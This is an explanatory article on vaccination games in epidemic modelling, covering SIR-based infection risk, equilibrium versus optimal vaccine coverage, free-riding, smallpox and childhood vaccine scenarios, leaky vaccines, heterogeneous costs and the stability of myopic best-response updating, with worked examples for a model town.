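# Vaccination games in epidemic models: myopic best response, learning from success, and vaccine uptake

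## What a vaccination game contains

A vaccination game is a mathematical model that combines the spread of an infectious disease with people's decisions about whether to get vaccinated against it. An epidemic model gives the risk of infection at each level of vaccination, and a model of choice gives the number of people who want the vaccine at each level of risk. As more people get vaccinated, the others become safer and have less reason to do the same. Epidemiologists and economists use these models to estimate how many people will get vaccinated under a voluntary programme, and how far that falls short of the level that would be best for the whole population.

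The early work grew out of the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine in England. Fine and Clarkson (1986), in *Individual versus public priorities in the determination of optimal vaccination policies*, noted that governments tend to judge a vaccine by its financial cost, while individuals judge it by the risks they perceive, and that some vaccines also protect unvaccinated neighbours. They found that, under a broad range of conditions, rational and informed individuals would choose a lower uptake than the community would if it acted as one. They used this result to measure how the public's view of the pertussis vaccine's risk had changed over thirty years of vaccination in England.

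Economists began studying the problem in the 1990s, partly through work on AIDS. In a 1993 book, Philipson and Posner assumed that people want more protection against disease when it is more common, and in 1997 Francis added the demand for a vaccine to a standard epidemic model. The present form of the model comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003) used game theory to study voluntary vaccination ahead of a bioterrorist attack, and *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) applied it to childhood diseases.

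### The epidemic model

Most vaccination games use the SIR model or a close relative of it. The model divides a population into three groups: people who are susceptible to the infection (S), people who are infected and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered or otherwise left the chain of transmission (R). Each letter stands for a share of the population. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, give the equations for how the shares change over time:

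dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

A new infection requires a susceptible person to meet an infected one, so the equations multiply S by I. The contagion rate β sets how quickly these meetings produce new cases, and the recovery rate γ sets how quickly infected people stop being infectious. The equations assume a large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. People mostly meet their families, colleagues and schoolmates, and some later models replace this assumption with a network of contacts.

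Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 2.5, the first case infects two or three people, each of them infects two or three more, and the outbreak grows until too few susceptible people remain to keep it growing.

Vaccination takes people out of the susceptible group before the outbreak starts. Coverage, written p, is the share of the population that is vaccinated at a given moment, and uptake is the flow of people getting vaccinated over time. With a perfect vaccine, one that blocks infection completely, coverage p leaves a share 1 − p susceptible, so an early case infects only R0 × (1 − p) people. The outbreak dies away when this number is below one, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0, the critical coverage or herd immunity threshold.

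For R0 = 2.5, the critical coverage is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. Vardavas, Breban and Blower (2007) used these values for influenza in *Can Influenza Epidemics Be Prevented by Voluntary Vaccination?* Estimates of R0 for seasonal strains are nearer 1.3, which would put the critical coverage at about 23%. An R0 of 2.5 is closer to that of the 1918 pandemic. Measles, with an R0 of 12 to 18, needs 92 to 94% coverage.

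Below the threshold, vaccination still protects unvaccinated people, because a vaccinated person cannot catch the infection or pass it on. This effect appears in the infection risk q(p), the probability that an unvaccinated person catches the disease when coverage is p. For a town of 1,000 people with a perfect vaccine and R0 = 2.5, the SIR equations, run from a few initial cases to the end of the outbreak, give a risk of about 0.89 if nobody is vaccinated. The risk falls to about 0.37 for each unvaccinated person if 500 people are vaccinated, and close to zero if 600 are, although the other 400 have no immunity.

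Under the same equations, when 500 people in the town are already vaccinated, one more vaccination prevents about 1.7 infections on average. Of these, 0.37 is the vaccinated person's own expected infection, and the remaining 1.4 or so are infections of other people.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and free-riding

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person who chose it. In a vaccination game both options have drawbacks, so payoffs are usually negative and the better option is the one with the less negative payoff. Modellers measure payoffs in different units. *Game theoretic modelling of infectious disease dynamics and intervention methods* (Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues, 2019) lists the risk of death or illness, money, and years of life adjusted for health. The drawbacks of vaccination can include the price, the time, a sore arm and the fear of side effects, and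 the model uses them as the person perceives them.

The decision depends only on the relative cost, c, which is the cost of vaccination divided by the cost of infection. Molina and Earn (2015), in *Game theory of pre-emptive vaccination before bioterrorism or accidental release of smallpox*, use this ratio of risks alone, since dividing every payoff by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. If infection has a cost of 1 and vaccination a cost of 0.2, then c = 0.2, and a person is indifferent between taking the vaccine and running a one-in-five risk of the disease.

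The running example is a town of 1,000 with R0 = 2.5, a critical coverage of 0.60, a perfect vaccine, an infection cost of 1 and a vaccination cost of 0.2. Vaccinating has a payoff of −0.2, and staying unvaccinated has a payoff of −q(p), where q(p) is the infection risk. The payoff gain, meaning the payoff of vaccinating minus that of staying unvaccinated, is therefore q(p) − 0.2.

| People vaccinated | Infection risk if unvaccinated | Payoff gain from vaccinating | Total cost to the town |
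|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | +0.69 | 893 |
| 300 | 0.71 | +0.51 | 559 |
| 500 | 0.37 | +0.17 | 286 |
| 600 | 0 | −0.20 | 120 |
| 800 | 0 | −0.20 | 160 |

With 500 people vaccinated, an unvaccinated resident would do better to get the vaccine, but with 600 vaccinated, a vaccinated resident would have done better without it. Somewhere between the two, the infection risk equals 0.2, and nobody can improve their own payoff by switching while everyone else's choice stays the same. This state is a Nash equilibrium, and the coverage at that point is the equilibrium coverage.

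Bauch and colleagues point out that universal vaccination can never be an equilibrium when the vaccine has any drawback, because a person who skips it in a fully vaccinated population is protected anyway and avoids the drawback. Zero vaccination can be an equilibrium. For example, if people in the town thought vaccination was more than 0.89 times as bad as infection, nobody would want it even if no one else were vaccinated. The equilibrium determines how many people vaccinate but not which people. Coverage is equal whether the same 55% always vaccinate or everyone vaccinates with probability 0.55.

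The last column of the table gives the total cost of vaccination and infection across the population, which is lowest when 600 people are vaccinated. Fewer vaccinations allow the disease to spread, and more add cost without preventing any infections. The coverage with the lowest total cost is the group optimum. In this example it equals the critical coverage, but it need not in general. In the smallpox models, for instance, the attack may never happen, and a vaccination campaign can still begin after an attack.

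The gap between the equilibrium and the group optimum comes from free-riding, which means staying unvaccinated while other people's vaccination provides the protection. In *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, Ntais and Talias (2026) give a condition for free-riding in which the cost of vaccinating is greater than the benefit to the person but smaller than the benefit to that person and everyone else combined. The town meets this condition when 580 residents are vaccinated. The infection risk is then about 0.09, so an unvaccinated resident who weighs only their own risk will decline a vaccine that costs 0.2, even though one more vaccination would prevent nearly two infections across the town.

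*Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* suggests that the success of a voluntary programme may reduce its uptake, because the risk of infection falls as immunity builds while the perceived risk of the vaccine stays the same. Coverage can also drop for other reasons, and Ntais and Talias single out mistrust, misinformation and poor access to vaccination as causes that payoff calculations handle badly. A vaccine refuser, someone who will not vaccinate whatever the payoffs, gets the same protection as a free-rider but would not respond to a cheaper vaccine or a worse epidemic.

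Bauch and colleagues liken the conflict to the prisoner's dilemma, and Molina and Earn liken it to the tragedy of the commons, with herd immunity as the shared pasture. The prisoner's dilemma is a loose comparison, because in that game the selfish choice gives a better payoff whatever the others do, whereas in the town the first person to vaccinate gains 0.69. Ntais and Talias suggest that the "snowdrift" game may fit better, depending on the disease and the social setting. In that game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowbank. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

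### Choosing every year or once

The influenza vaccine protects for less than a year, so people decide again before each season whether to get vaccinated. Coverage starts again from zero, the effects of a bad decision last one winter, and everyone remembers the last season's outcome when they next choose. The infection risk here is the risk over a single epidemic, as in the town.

Vaccines against measles or mumps give lasting protection, and parents decide once for each child. Bauch and Earn's game models this kind of vaccination. Coverage in the whole population changes slowly, as each year's births replace older people. Births also add susceptible infants steadily, so the infection can persist for decades instead of burning out in a season. Parents therefore weigh the child's risk over many years.

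Vaccination is also irreversible, whereas a parent who has held back can still vaccinate later. The same was true of the first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, over a shorter period of months. The share of people with at least one dose could only rise, and anyone still waiting could watch case numbers and reports of side effects before deciding.

The setting limits what people can learn from. Vardavas and colleagues gave the individuals in their influenza model a memory of earlier seasons. They explain that the smallpox and childhood vaccination models did not need one because people make those decisions only once. Chang and colleagues call a game "iterative" only when people can decide repeatedly during one epidemic, so a choice made every autumn before the influenza season counts as "non-iterative".

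### How people revise their choices

The Nash equilibrium is a resting point. Whether and how a population reaches it depends on the rule people use to revise their decisions. Three such rules recur in the literature.

Under myopic best response, a person compares the payoffs of vaccinating and not vaccinating as they look now and chooses the option with the higher payoff. The rule is myopic because this person, called a myopic rationalist, ignores how others will react and what will happen in later seasons.

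A success-based learner tends to copy another person's choice if it seems to have turned out better. Bauch's *Dynamic games with imitation predict vaccinating behaviour* builds a model on this rule, usually called imitation, in which the comparison also depends on how common the disease is.

An experience-based learner repeats or drops a choice depending on how it turned out for them before. In the influenza model of Vardavas and colleagues, someone who skipped the vaccine and fell ill becomes more likely to vaccinate the following year.

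"Learning from success" could describe either of the last two rules, which are different models. Suppose half the town vaccinates and an epidemic follows. A vaccinated resident has stayed well at a cost of 0.2, while about 63% of the unvaccinated have stayed well at no cost. If the resident is a success-based learner and compares outcomes with one of these neighbours, the neighbour's is better, so the resident becomes more likely to drop the vaccine. If the resident learns from experience as Vardavas and colleagues assume, vaccination was worthwhile because there was an epidemic, so the resident becomes more likely to repeat it. A myopic rationalist would ignore both outcomes and, expecting coverage to stay at one half, vaccinate because an infection risk of 0.37 is worse than a vaccination cost of 0.2.

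Chang and colleagues divide the field into "imitation" and "self-evaluation". Self-evaluation covers two of the three rules, because it includes both people who remember their own results and people who calculate the current payoffs.

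## Setting the payoffs and finding the equilibrium coverage

In the table for the town, the equilibrium lies between 500 and 600 vaccinated residents. Finding it exactly takes two equations, one for the infection risk at each level of coverage and one for the point at which people are indifferent between vaccinating and not.

### One epidemic a year

In the SIR model, each infected person makes an average of R0 contacts close enough to infect someone susceptible, and these contacts fall at random across the whole population. Over the season a share (1 − p)q of the population catches the infection, because a share 1 − p is unvaccinated and each of those people has a probability q of catching it. The average resident therefore has R0(1 − p)q infectious contacts. When events fall at random with a known average, the probability of having none is exp(−average), where exp is the exponential function.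 An unvaccinated person escapes only by having none, so

1 − q = exp(−R0(1 − p)q)

which rearranges to q = 1 − exp(−R0(1 − p)q). Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018), in *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage*, reach the same equation by comparing the susceptible share at the start of an influenza season with the share left at the end.

The unknown q appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to find it by trial. With half the town vaccinated, q = 0.37 works, because 1 − exp(−2.5 × 0.5 × 0.37) is also 0.37. Zero is always a solution, and it is the only one when coverage is at or above the critical level. Below that level, the positive solution gives the risk of infection in an epidemic.

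The equilibrium coverage, written p*, is easier to calculate than the risk, because people are indifferent exactly when q(p) = c. Putting c in place of q and taking logarithms gives

ln(1 − c) = −R0(1 − p*)c

p* = 1 + ln(1 − c)/(R0 c)

The formula applies if c is below 0.89, the town's infection risk when nobody is vaccinated. The risk falls steadily as coverage rises, so it equals c at only one level of coverage, and the equilibrium is unique.

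For the town, ln(0.8) is −0.223 and R0 × c is 0.5, so p* = 1 − 0.446, or about 0.554. At the equilibrium, 554 residents get vaccinated and 446 do not. One in five of the unvaccinated catch the disease, or 89 people, about 9% of the town. The vaccinations cost 111 and the infections cost 89, for a total of 200, or 0.20 per person, compared with 0.12 at the critical coverage.

The average cost of 0.20 is the same as if everyone vaccinated, because both options have the same expected cost at the equilibrium and vaccinating costs c. Free-riding therefore cancels everything the town could have saved by leaving 400 people unvaccinated. The average cost at the critical coverage is c(1 − 1/R0), so the equilibrium cost is always R0/(R0 − 1) times as high. In the town, that makes it 67% higher, whatever the vaccine costs.

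### Why a small shortfall is expensive

The equilibrium is fewer than five percentage points below the critical coverage, yet the 46 missing vaccinations lead to 89 infections. An epidemic stops growing when the number of susceptible people falls to the critical level, which is 400 in the town. Many people are still infectious then and go on to infect others, so the number of susceptible people ends about as far below 400 as it started above it, falling from 446 to 357. Near the critical coverage, each missing vaccination allows about two infections and saves the town only 0.2.

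| Relative cost c | Equilibrium coverage | Share of the town infected | Cost per person at equilibrium | Cost per person at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.8% | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.083 | 58.2% | 3.5% | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 55.4% | 8.9% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 27.7% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 19.5% | 64.4% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The second row uses a relative cost of one-twelfth, which Xin and colleagues chose for their simulations and which is near the top of the range estimated for influenza in the United States. If people's perceptions matched those estimates, the gap would probably be smaller for influenza than in the running example, which uses 0.2.

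Any positive cost keeps coverage below the threshold, even with a perfect vaccine. At equilibrium, an unvaccinated person's infection risk equals c, which is possible only if coverage is low enough for an epidemic. Halving the vaccine's cost to 0.1 would raise coverage to about 58% and cut infections to 4% of the town. Coverage would reach the threshold only if the vaccine had no net cost, perhaps because a payment offset the inconvenience.

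The critical coverage is also the optimum for the group only if vaccination is not too costly. Xin and colleagues prove that it is optimal whenever infection costs at least as much as vaccination. Below the threshold, every vaccination prevents more than one infection across the population, so the group gains by vaccinating until an epidemic is impossible. If vaccination costs more than twice as much as infection, the optimum is lower than the critical coverage. If it costs between one and two times as much as infection and R0 is sufficiently high, they find that the best policy may be to vaccinate nobody, but that once a campaign has come close to the threshold, reaching it gives a lower total cost than stopping there.

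Smallpox is a difficult case for the claim that self-interested people won't vaccinate enough to eradicate a disease, because it was eradicated even though vaccination was voluntary in many places (Perisic and Bauch, 2009, *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*). The equations above assume that people mix at random, so they leave out the warning people get when a friend or relative falls sick.

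### Vaccinating against a smallpox attack

The smallpox study of 2003 applied the same reasoning to a disease that had been eradicated. After the attacks of 2001, the United States government was considering voluntary vaccination of the public in case terrorists released the virus. Bauch and colleagues gave each person two strategies and measured the payoff of each as a risk of death. A "vaccinator" gets the vaccine before any attack, and a "delayer" seeks it only if an attack happens.

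A vaccinator has a one-in-a-million risk of dying from the vaccine. A delayer has no risk unless there is an attack, in which case they either catch smallpox, which kills 30% of those infected, or reach the emergency vaccination campaign in time and take the vaccine's risk. To find the delayer's chance of infection, Bauch and colleagues used an SIR-type model with an added stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. Emergency vaccination starts two weeks after the attack and continues until no susceptible people remain.

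| Quantity | Main estimate | Range in the sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 5 | 3.5 to 6 |
| Time from infection to becoming infectious | 11 days | fixed |
| Infectious time before isolation | 3 days | fixed |
| Delay before emergency vaccination | 14 days | 7 to 21 days |
| Emergency vaccination rate | 10% a day | 5% to 15% a day |
| Risk of death from the vaccine | 1 in 1,000,000 | fixed |
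| Risk of death from smallpox | 30% | fixed |
| Probability of an attack | 1% | 0.1% to 5% |
| People exposed in the attack | 5,000 | 100 to 20,000 |

With a 1% chance of an attack, waiting is as dangerous as the vaccine when someone who delays vaccination has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of catching smallpox after an attack. In the epidemic model, this happens at 19% coverage. The group optimum, which minimises total expected deaths from the vaccine and smallpox, is 47%. Both are far below the 80% required in the basic model when R0 = 5, because unvaccinated people can fall back on the emergency campaign.

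Expected deaths are 54% higher at the equilibrium than at the group optimum. In a population of 290 million, about the size of the United States at the time, that is roughly 290 expected deaths rather than 188. These averages include the 99% chance that no attack happens. If an attack did happen, the same figures imply about 23,000 deaths under voluntary vaccination and about 5,000 at the group optimum.

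Several inputs were guesses, and the paper gives no source for the probability of an attack. Bauch and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The equilibrium never exceeded the group optimum. On average, equilibrium coverage was 48% and the group optimum was 65%, and expected deaths were 22% higher at the equilibrium. The choice of ranges affects these averages but not the direction of the gap. Allowing for some immunity remaining from vaccination before eradication barely changed the gap. Counting illness caused by the vaccine lowered the average levels to 17% and 36%, but the gap stayed about as large. The two levels were close only when emergency vaccination was both very fast and very early.

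In this game, a faster emergency response may not reduce expected deaths. When some people vaccinate in advance and others wait, both groups must face the same risk of death, one in a million. A better response makes waiting safer, so fewer people vaccinate in advance, until the risk of waiting has risen back to one in a million. Molina and Earn compared several kinds of emergency campaign and found that more effort did not change expected deaths until it was great enough that nobody vaccinated in advance. For a campaign that starts immediately and proceeds at a constant rate, the threshold is 1.5% of the population a day. A delay raises this threshold, in some cases beyond what is practical, and then only a safer vaccine would reduce deaths.

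The model predicted 19% coverage, but in polls at the time about 60% of Americans said they would choose vaccination before an attack. Bauch and colleagues suggested that people may have overestimated the probability or size of an attack, or the speed of an outbreak compared with the response. They calculated that a perceived attack risk of 4.7%, instead of 1%, would produce 60% coverage. This reconciles the model with the polls but does not support the model, because adjusting one unknown belief could reproduce many other poll results too. They proposed testing this by asking people directly how likely they thought an attack was and comparing the answers with the model.

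### Childhood vaccines

In Bauch and Earn's game of 2004, births keep the infection in circulation, at a level where each case leads to one more. This holds the susceptible share of the population at 1/R0. Without any infection, the susceptible share would be 1 − p, everyone who missed the vaccine. In the model, the first share divided by the second, 1/(R0(1 − p)), is the probability that an unvaccinated person goes through life without catching the disease. The lifetime infection risk is therefore

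1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

Parents are indifferent when this equals r, the perceived risk from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk from infection. It plays the same part as c in the yearly game. Solving for p gives the equilibrium coverage:

p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

*Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2023) extends this model. Its solution for a perfect vaccine is the same formula, written in terms of how much worse the disease is than the vaccine. Nobody vaccinates once r reaches 1 − 1/R0.

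With the running example's values of R0 = 2.5 and r = 0.2, the equilibrium coverage is 50%, compared with 55% in the yearly game. A single epidemic infects more people than are needed to stop its growth, while an infection that circulates steadily does not. At the same coverage, going unvaccinated is therefore less risky when the infection circulates steadily, and parents have a little less reason to vaccinate.

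Bauch and Earn concluded that when a scare raises the perceived risk of a vaccine, uptake tends to fall further for diseases with a high R0, such as measles and pertussis. The formula supports this for severe scares. The table below compares a moderately contagious disease with one as contagious as measles.

| Perceived relative risk r | Coverage if R0 = 5 | Coverage if R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 93% |
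| 0.5 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

If parents believe the vaccine is as dangerous as the disease, coverage falls by 80 percentage points for the less contagious disease and by 93 for the more contagious one, because its coverage starts higher. A milder scare reverses the order. At r = 0.5, coverage falls by 20 points for the less contagious disease and by only 7 for the more contagious one, because unvaccinated children would have a high risk of catching it even if there were few of them. The claim about contagious diseases therefore holds only if the scare makes the vaccine look nearly as harmful as the infection.

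Bauch and Earn also concluded that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if the perceived risk drops a great deal. The payoffs show one reason. Suppose R0 is 15 and a scare leads parents to think that the vaccine is 1.5 times as bad as the disease. At 93% coverage an unvaccinated child is almost safe from infection, so a parent who refuses the vaccine gains about 1.45, on a scale where infection is a loss of 1. Now suppose that nobody vaccinates and the perceived risk then returns to 0.01. The first parents to vaccinate again gain 0.92, but the gain falls to about 0.66 at 80% coverage, 0.32 at 90% and 0.04 at 93%. Parents therefore gain almost nothing by vaccinating in the last part of the recovery, where it would protect the most people.

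The formula gives the same coverage before and after a scare if perceptions fully recover. If r falls from 1.5 only to 0.5, coverage settles at 87%, too low to stop measles from circulating. The equilibrium calculation doesn't show how quickly parents respond to these gains, which depends on the decision rule.

### Vaccines that sometimes fail

With a perfect vaccine, the payoff gain from vaccinating falls steadily as coverage rises, so there is only one equilibrium. Augsburger and colleagues showed that this can change with a "leaky" vaccine, which lowers the chance of infection at each exposure without removing it. If the disease is very common, vaccinated people are exposed so often that the vaccine may eventually fail. Higher coverage makes exposures rarer and the vaccine more likely to protect for life, so at first the incentive to vaccinate can grow as more people do. As coverage rises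 further, herd immunity increasingly protects unvaccinated people too, and the incentive shrinks again.

Suppose R0 is 5, the vaccine blocks 85% of infections at each exposure, and vaccination has a cost of 0.435 relative to infection. If nobody else is vaccinated, their formulas give a person a lifetime infection risk of 80% without the vaccine and 37.5% with it. The reduction of 42.5 percentage points is slightly less than the 43.5 needed to justify the cost, so nobody wants the vaccine. At 40% coverage, the two risks are about 74% and 30%, so the reduction is 44 points and vaccination is worthwhile.

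This population has three equilibria, with coverage at zero, about 21% and about 62%. The middle one is unstable. If coverage is slightly below 21%, each person does better without the vaccine, and coverage falls to zero. If it is slightly above, coverage climbs towards 62%. Augsburger and colleagues point out that a temporary fall in coverage could become permanent. A mandate that raised coverage above the middle level would restore the higher equilibrium, and people would then continue to vaccinate by choice.

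For a vaccine good enough to eliminate the disease, this can happen only if R0 is above about 2.62, so it would not happen in the town, where R0 is 2.5. The vaccine must also be less effective than 1 − 1/(R0 − 1)², and how bad people think it is compared with the disease must fall within a certain range. For measles, with an R0 of 15 and the 97% effectiveness that Augsburger and colleagues quote for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, three equilibria exist only if people think the vaccine is between about 64% and 70% as bad as measles.

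The leak has a larger effect at the top of that range. With a perfect measles vaccine, coverage would fall gradually, reaching zero when people thought the vaccine 93% as bad as the disease. With the leaky vaccine, coverage is still about 66% when the perceived relative cost is just under 0.70, and it drops to zero just above that. A severe scare could therefore make coverage collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually.

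This result depends on how the vaccine fails. An "all-or-nothing" vaccine protects some people completely and does nothing for the rest. The payoffs suggest that it allows only one equilibrium, although Augsburger and colleagues expected several here too. If the vaccine works for 90% of people, vaccinating always removes 90% of an unvaccinated person's risk. That risk falls as coverage rises, so the gain from vaccinating falls too, which rules out a second equilibrium. Modellers who want to know whether a population could tip into refusing a vaccine therefore need to know how the vaccine fails, not just its overall effectiveness.

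### Costs that differ from person to person

Everyone in the games so far has the same payoffs, but in reality a needle is worse for some people than for others, and influenza is more dangerous for a frail person than for a healthy one. When payoffs differ, the people for whom vaccination is least bad compared with infection get vaccinated, and the rest do not.

Alvarez-Pardo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling vaccination decisions in heterogeneous populations*, generalise Bauch and Earn's game by giving each person their own relative cost. This is the perceived cost of vaccination divided by the perceived cost of infection, adjusted for the person's susceptibility and the vaccine's effectiveness. People vaccinate in order from the lowest relative cost to the highest, and the infection risk falls as they do. The equilibrium is the coverage at which the next person's relative cost exceeds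 the remaining risk. Alvarez-Pardo and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique. It is below the critical coverage unless the perceived cost of vaccination is zero for everyone who would have to be vaccinated to reach that level.

They also find that R0 determines whether differences between people raise or lower coverage. To see why, suppose relative costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, so the average is still 0.2.

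- For R0 = 1.5, coverage is 26%, compared with 17% if everyone's cost is 0.2. Only a small part of the population needs to vaccinate to bring the risk down, and those people have below-average costs.
- For R0 = 2.5, it is 50% in both cases, because the person at the margin is in the middle of the line and has a cost of exactly 0.2.
- For R0 = 15, it is about 90% instead of 92%, because the last people needed have above-average costs.

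The predictions of a model with one average cost would therefore be too optimistic for measles and too pessimistic for a mildly contagious disease. Alvarez-Pardo and colleagues conclude that health authorities should not use the same message for every disease after a scare. They also tested their model on COVID-19 survey data from 11 countries and from US states, where it did better than Bauch and Earn's single-cost version, even with small samples. However, they used population density as a crude substitute for each person's susceptibility, and a model in which everyone has the same cost is easy to outperform on data from people who clearly differ.

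Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information*, ask what a government can do if it knows how costs are distributed across the population but not each person's costs. In one version of their model, the vaccine costs everyone the same, while the harm from infection is spread evenly between zero and a maximum. If the vaccine costs a quarter of the worst-affected person's expected loss in an unvaccinated population, half the population vaccinates at equilibrium, while the group optimum is about 59%. A subsidy of a third of the vaccine's cost raises coverage to the optimum, and that fraction is the same for all costs at which some people vaccinate at equilibrium.

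This is more encouraging than the town, where no partial subsidy is enough. The results differ because Amann and Alyousuf assume that infection risk is proportional to the unvaccinated share of the population. The risk therefore never reaches zero while anyone is unvaccinated, and their model has no herd immunity threshold. This makes the equations easy to solve, but the threshold is what makes the final few percent of coverage so hard to obtain. Their result that too few people vaccinate is more robust. It holds whether people differ in the cost of the vaccine or in the harm from infection, and it holds for an imperfect vaccine until the vaccine is so poor that nobody should take it.

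The full model lets the costs of vaccination and infection vary at once, which distinguishes people for whom both are dangerous. They remain unvaccinated and depend on others to vaccinate, but calling them free-riders would be a mistake.

### Perceived and actual risk

The equilibrium formula combines R0, which describes how the disease spreads regardless of what people think, with the relative cost, which describes people's beliefs about the vaccine and the disease. Those beliefs can be badly wrong, and problems arise when a modeller uses a perceived quantity where the calculation needs an actual one, or the reverse.

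For many vaccines, the free-riding gap almost disappears when the model uses actual risks to predict behaviour. *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices fuel outbreaks*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, gives the death rate from measles as 1 in 500 and describes serious side effects of the vaccine as extraordinarily rare. If the vaccine killed one child in a million, a figure assumed for illustration, r would be 0.0005. If parents knew the actual risks and considered nothing else, Bauch and Earn's formula would then put coverage within a twentieth of a percentage point of the elimination threshold. Larger gaps must come from misperceived risks, from burdens such as time and travel, or from reasons outside the model.

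The opposite mistake is to use perceived harms to judge what is best for the population. Suppose the town's residents think the vaccine is 0.2 times as bad as infection when it is actually 0.02 times as bad. They still stop at 55% coverage, and 89 people still fall ill. Measured by perceived harm, the town loses 0.20 per person, 67% more than the minimum of 0.12. Measured by actual harm, it loses 0.10, more than eight times the minimum of 0.012. A planner who counted imagined side effects as real would greatly underestimate the share of the loss that higher coverage could prevent.

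People can also misjudge their chance of infection, which the basic game assumes they know exactly. If the residents thought their infection risk was half its true value, they would stop vaccinating once the true risk fell to 0.4 instead of 0.2. Coverage would be 49%, and about 20% of the town would catch the disease. Coverage would also be 49% if they judged the infection risk correctly but thought the vaccine was twice as bad as it is. Someone who sees only the coverage cannot tell these two towns apart, although the first needs better information about the epidemic and the second about the vaccine.

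## Updating by myopic best response

When 554 of the town's 1,000 residents vaccinate, nobody gains by switching, but the equilibrium calculation does not show how the town would reach that number. Under myopic best response, the simplest rule, people vaccinate before each season if the infection risk q(p) in the latest epidemic was greater than the relative cost c, and do not otherwise.

This choice is right if coverage stays at p, but other people see the same risk and are about to act on it.

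### Three versions in the town

Suppose half the town vaccinated last season, so the unvaccinated faced a 0.37 risk of infection. The vaccine costs 0.2, so vaccinating looks better. If every resident revises their choice before the next season, all 1,000 vaccinate and there is no epidemic. The risk is now zero, so the following season nobody vaccinates and 89% of the town falls ill. Coverage then alternates between 0 and 100% indefinitely. The average cost is about 0.55 per person per season, compared with 0.20 at the equilibrium. The town would do better if everyone vaccinated every season.

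Now suppose that only a tenth of the residents, chosen at random, revise before each season, while the rest repeat their last choice. If the risk is above 0.2, coverage goes from p to 0.9p + 0.1, and otherwise it goes to 0.9p. Starting from 0.50, coverage runs 0.55, 0.595, 0.536, 0.582. It keeps oscillating around the equilibrium coverage p* = 0.554 because everyone who revises in a given season makes the same choice. Once the oscillation starts, coverage stays between about 0.498 and 0.598. The width of this band equals the share of residents who revise each season, whatever the size of the town. Over the first dozen seasons, an average of about 11% of the town falls ill each season, compared with 9% at the equilibrium.

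The third version allows for people who misjudge payoffs or respond to them loosely. Under the logit rule, a person who revises vaccinates with probability

1/(1 + exp(−k(q(p) − c)))

where k is the sensitivity to the payoff gain. If k is zero, people toss a coin, and as k grows the rule approaches exact best response. With k = 10, a person vaccinates with probability 88% if they would gain 0.2 by it, 50% if they would gain nothing, and 12% if they would lose 0.2. The resting point moves slightly, to a coverage of about 0.548. The infection risk there is about 0.22, and the small gain of 0.02 leads 54.8% of those who revise to vaccinate, which keeps coverage where it is.

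| Season | Exact, everyone revises | Exact, a tenth revise | Logit, everyone revises | Logit, a tenth revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 55% | 85% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 59.5% | 12% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 53.6% | 99.8% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 58.2% | 12% | 54.8% |

Noise alone does not calm the town. If everyone revises under the logit rule, coverage still swings between 12% and nearly 100%.

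### The stability calculation

Whether coverage settles depends on what happens to a small deviation from the resting point. Let s be the share of people who revise each season and L(p) the logit probability of vaccinating at coverage p. Then

next season's coverage = (1 − s)p + sL(p)

If coverage starts slightly above the resting point, next season's deviation is this season's multiplied by 1 − s + sL′, where L′ is the slope of L there. The deviation shrinks to zero over time if this multiplier is between −1 and 1.

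The slope has two parts. One is the effect of coverage on risk, which comes from differentiating q = 1 − exp(−R0(1 − p)q):

q′ = −R0 q(1 − q)/(1 − R0(1 − p)(1 − q))

At p = 0.548 and q = 0.22, this is about −3.6, so one extra percentage point of coverage lowers the risk by 3.6 points. The other factor is the effect of risk on choice, kL(1 − L), which is 10 × 0.548 × 0.452, or about 2.5. Multiplying the two factors gives L′ ≈ −8.9.

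The multiplier is therefore 1 − 9.9s, which is above −1 only if s is below about 0.20. If a tenth of the town revises each season, the multiplier is close to zero and a disturbance disappears almost at once. If three-tenths revise, it is about −2, so a small excess of vaccination becomes a shortfall about twice as large, and the swings grow until they settle into a cycle.

A higher sensitivity lowers the limit. At k = 100, coverage settles only if fewer than about 2% of people revise each season. Under exact best response, it doesn't settle however small the share, which is why coverage kept cycling when a tenth of people revised exactly. At k = 1, coverage is stable near 52% even if everyone revises, but people this insensitive would vaccinate with a probability of 45% even if there were no infection.

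### The missing cycles in influenza vaccination

*Erratic Flu Vaccination Emerges from Short-Sighted Behavior in Contact Networks* (Cornforth, Reluga and colleagues, 2011) predicts similar swings in an influenza model where people differ in how many contacts they have. Each person knows their own number of contacts and last season's risk of infection per contact. People with more contacts run a higher risk, so only those above some number of contacts vaccinate.

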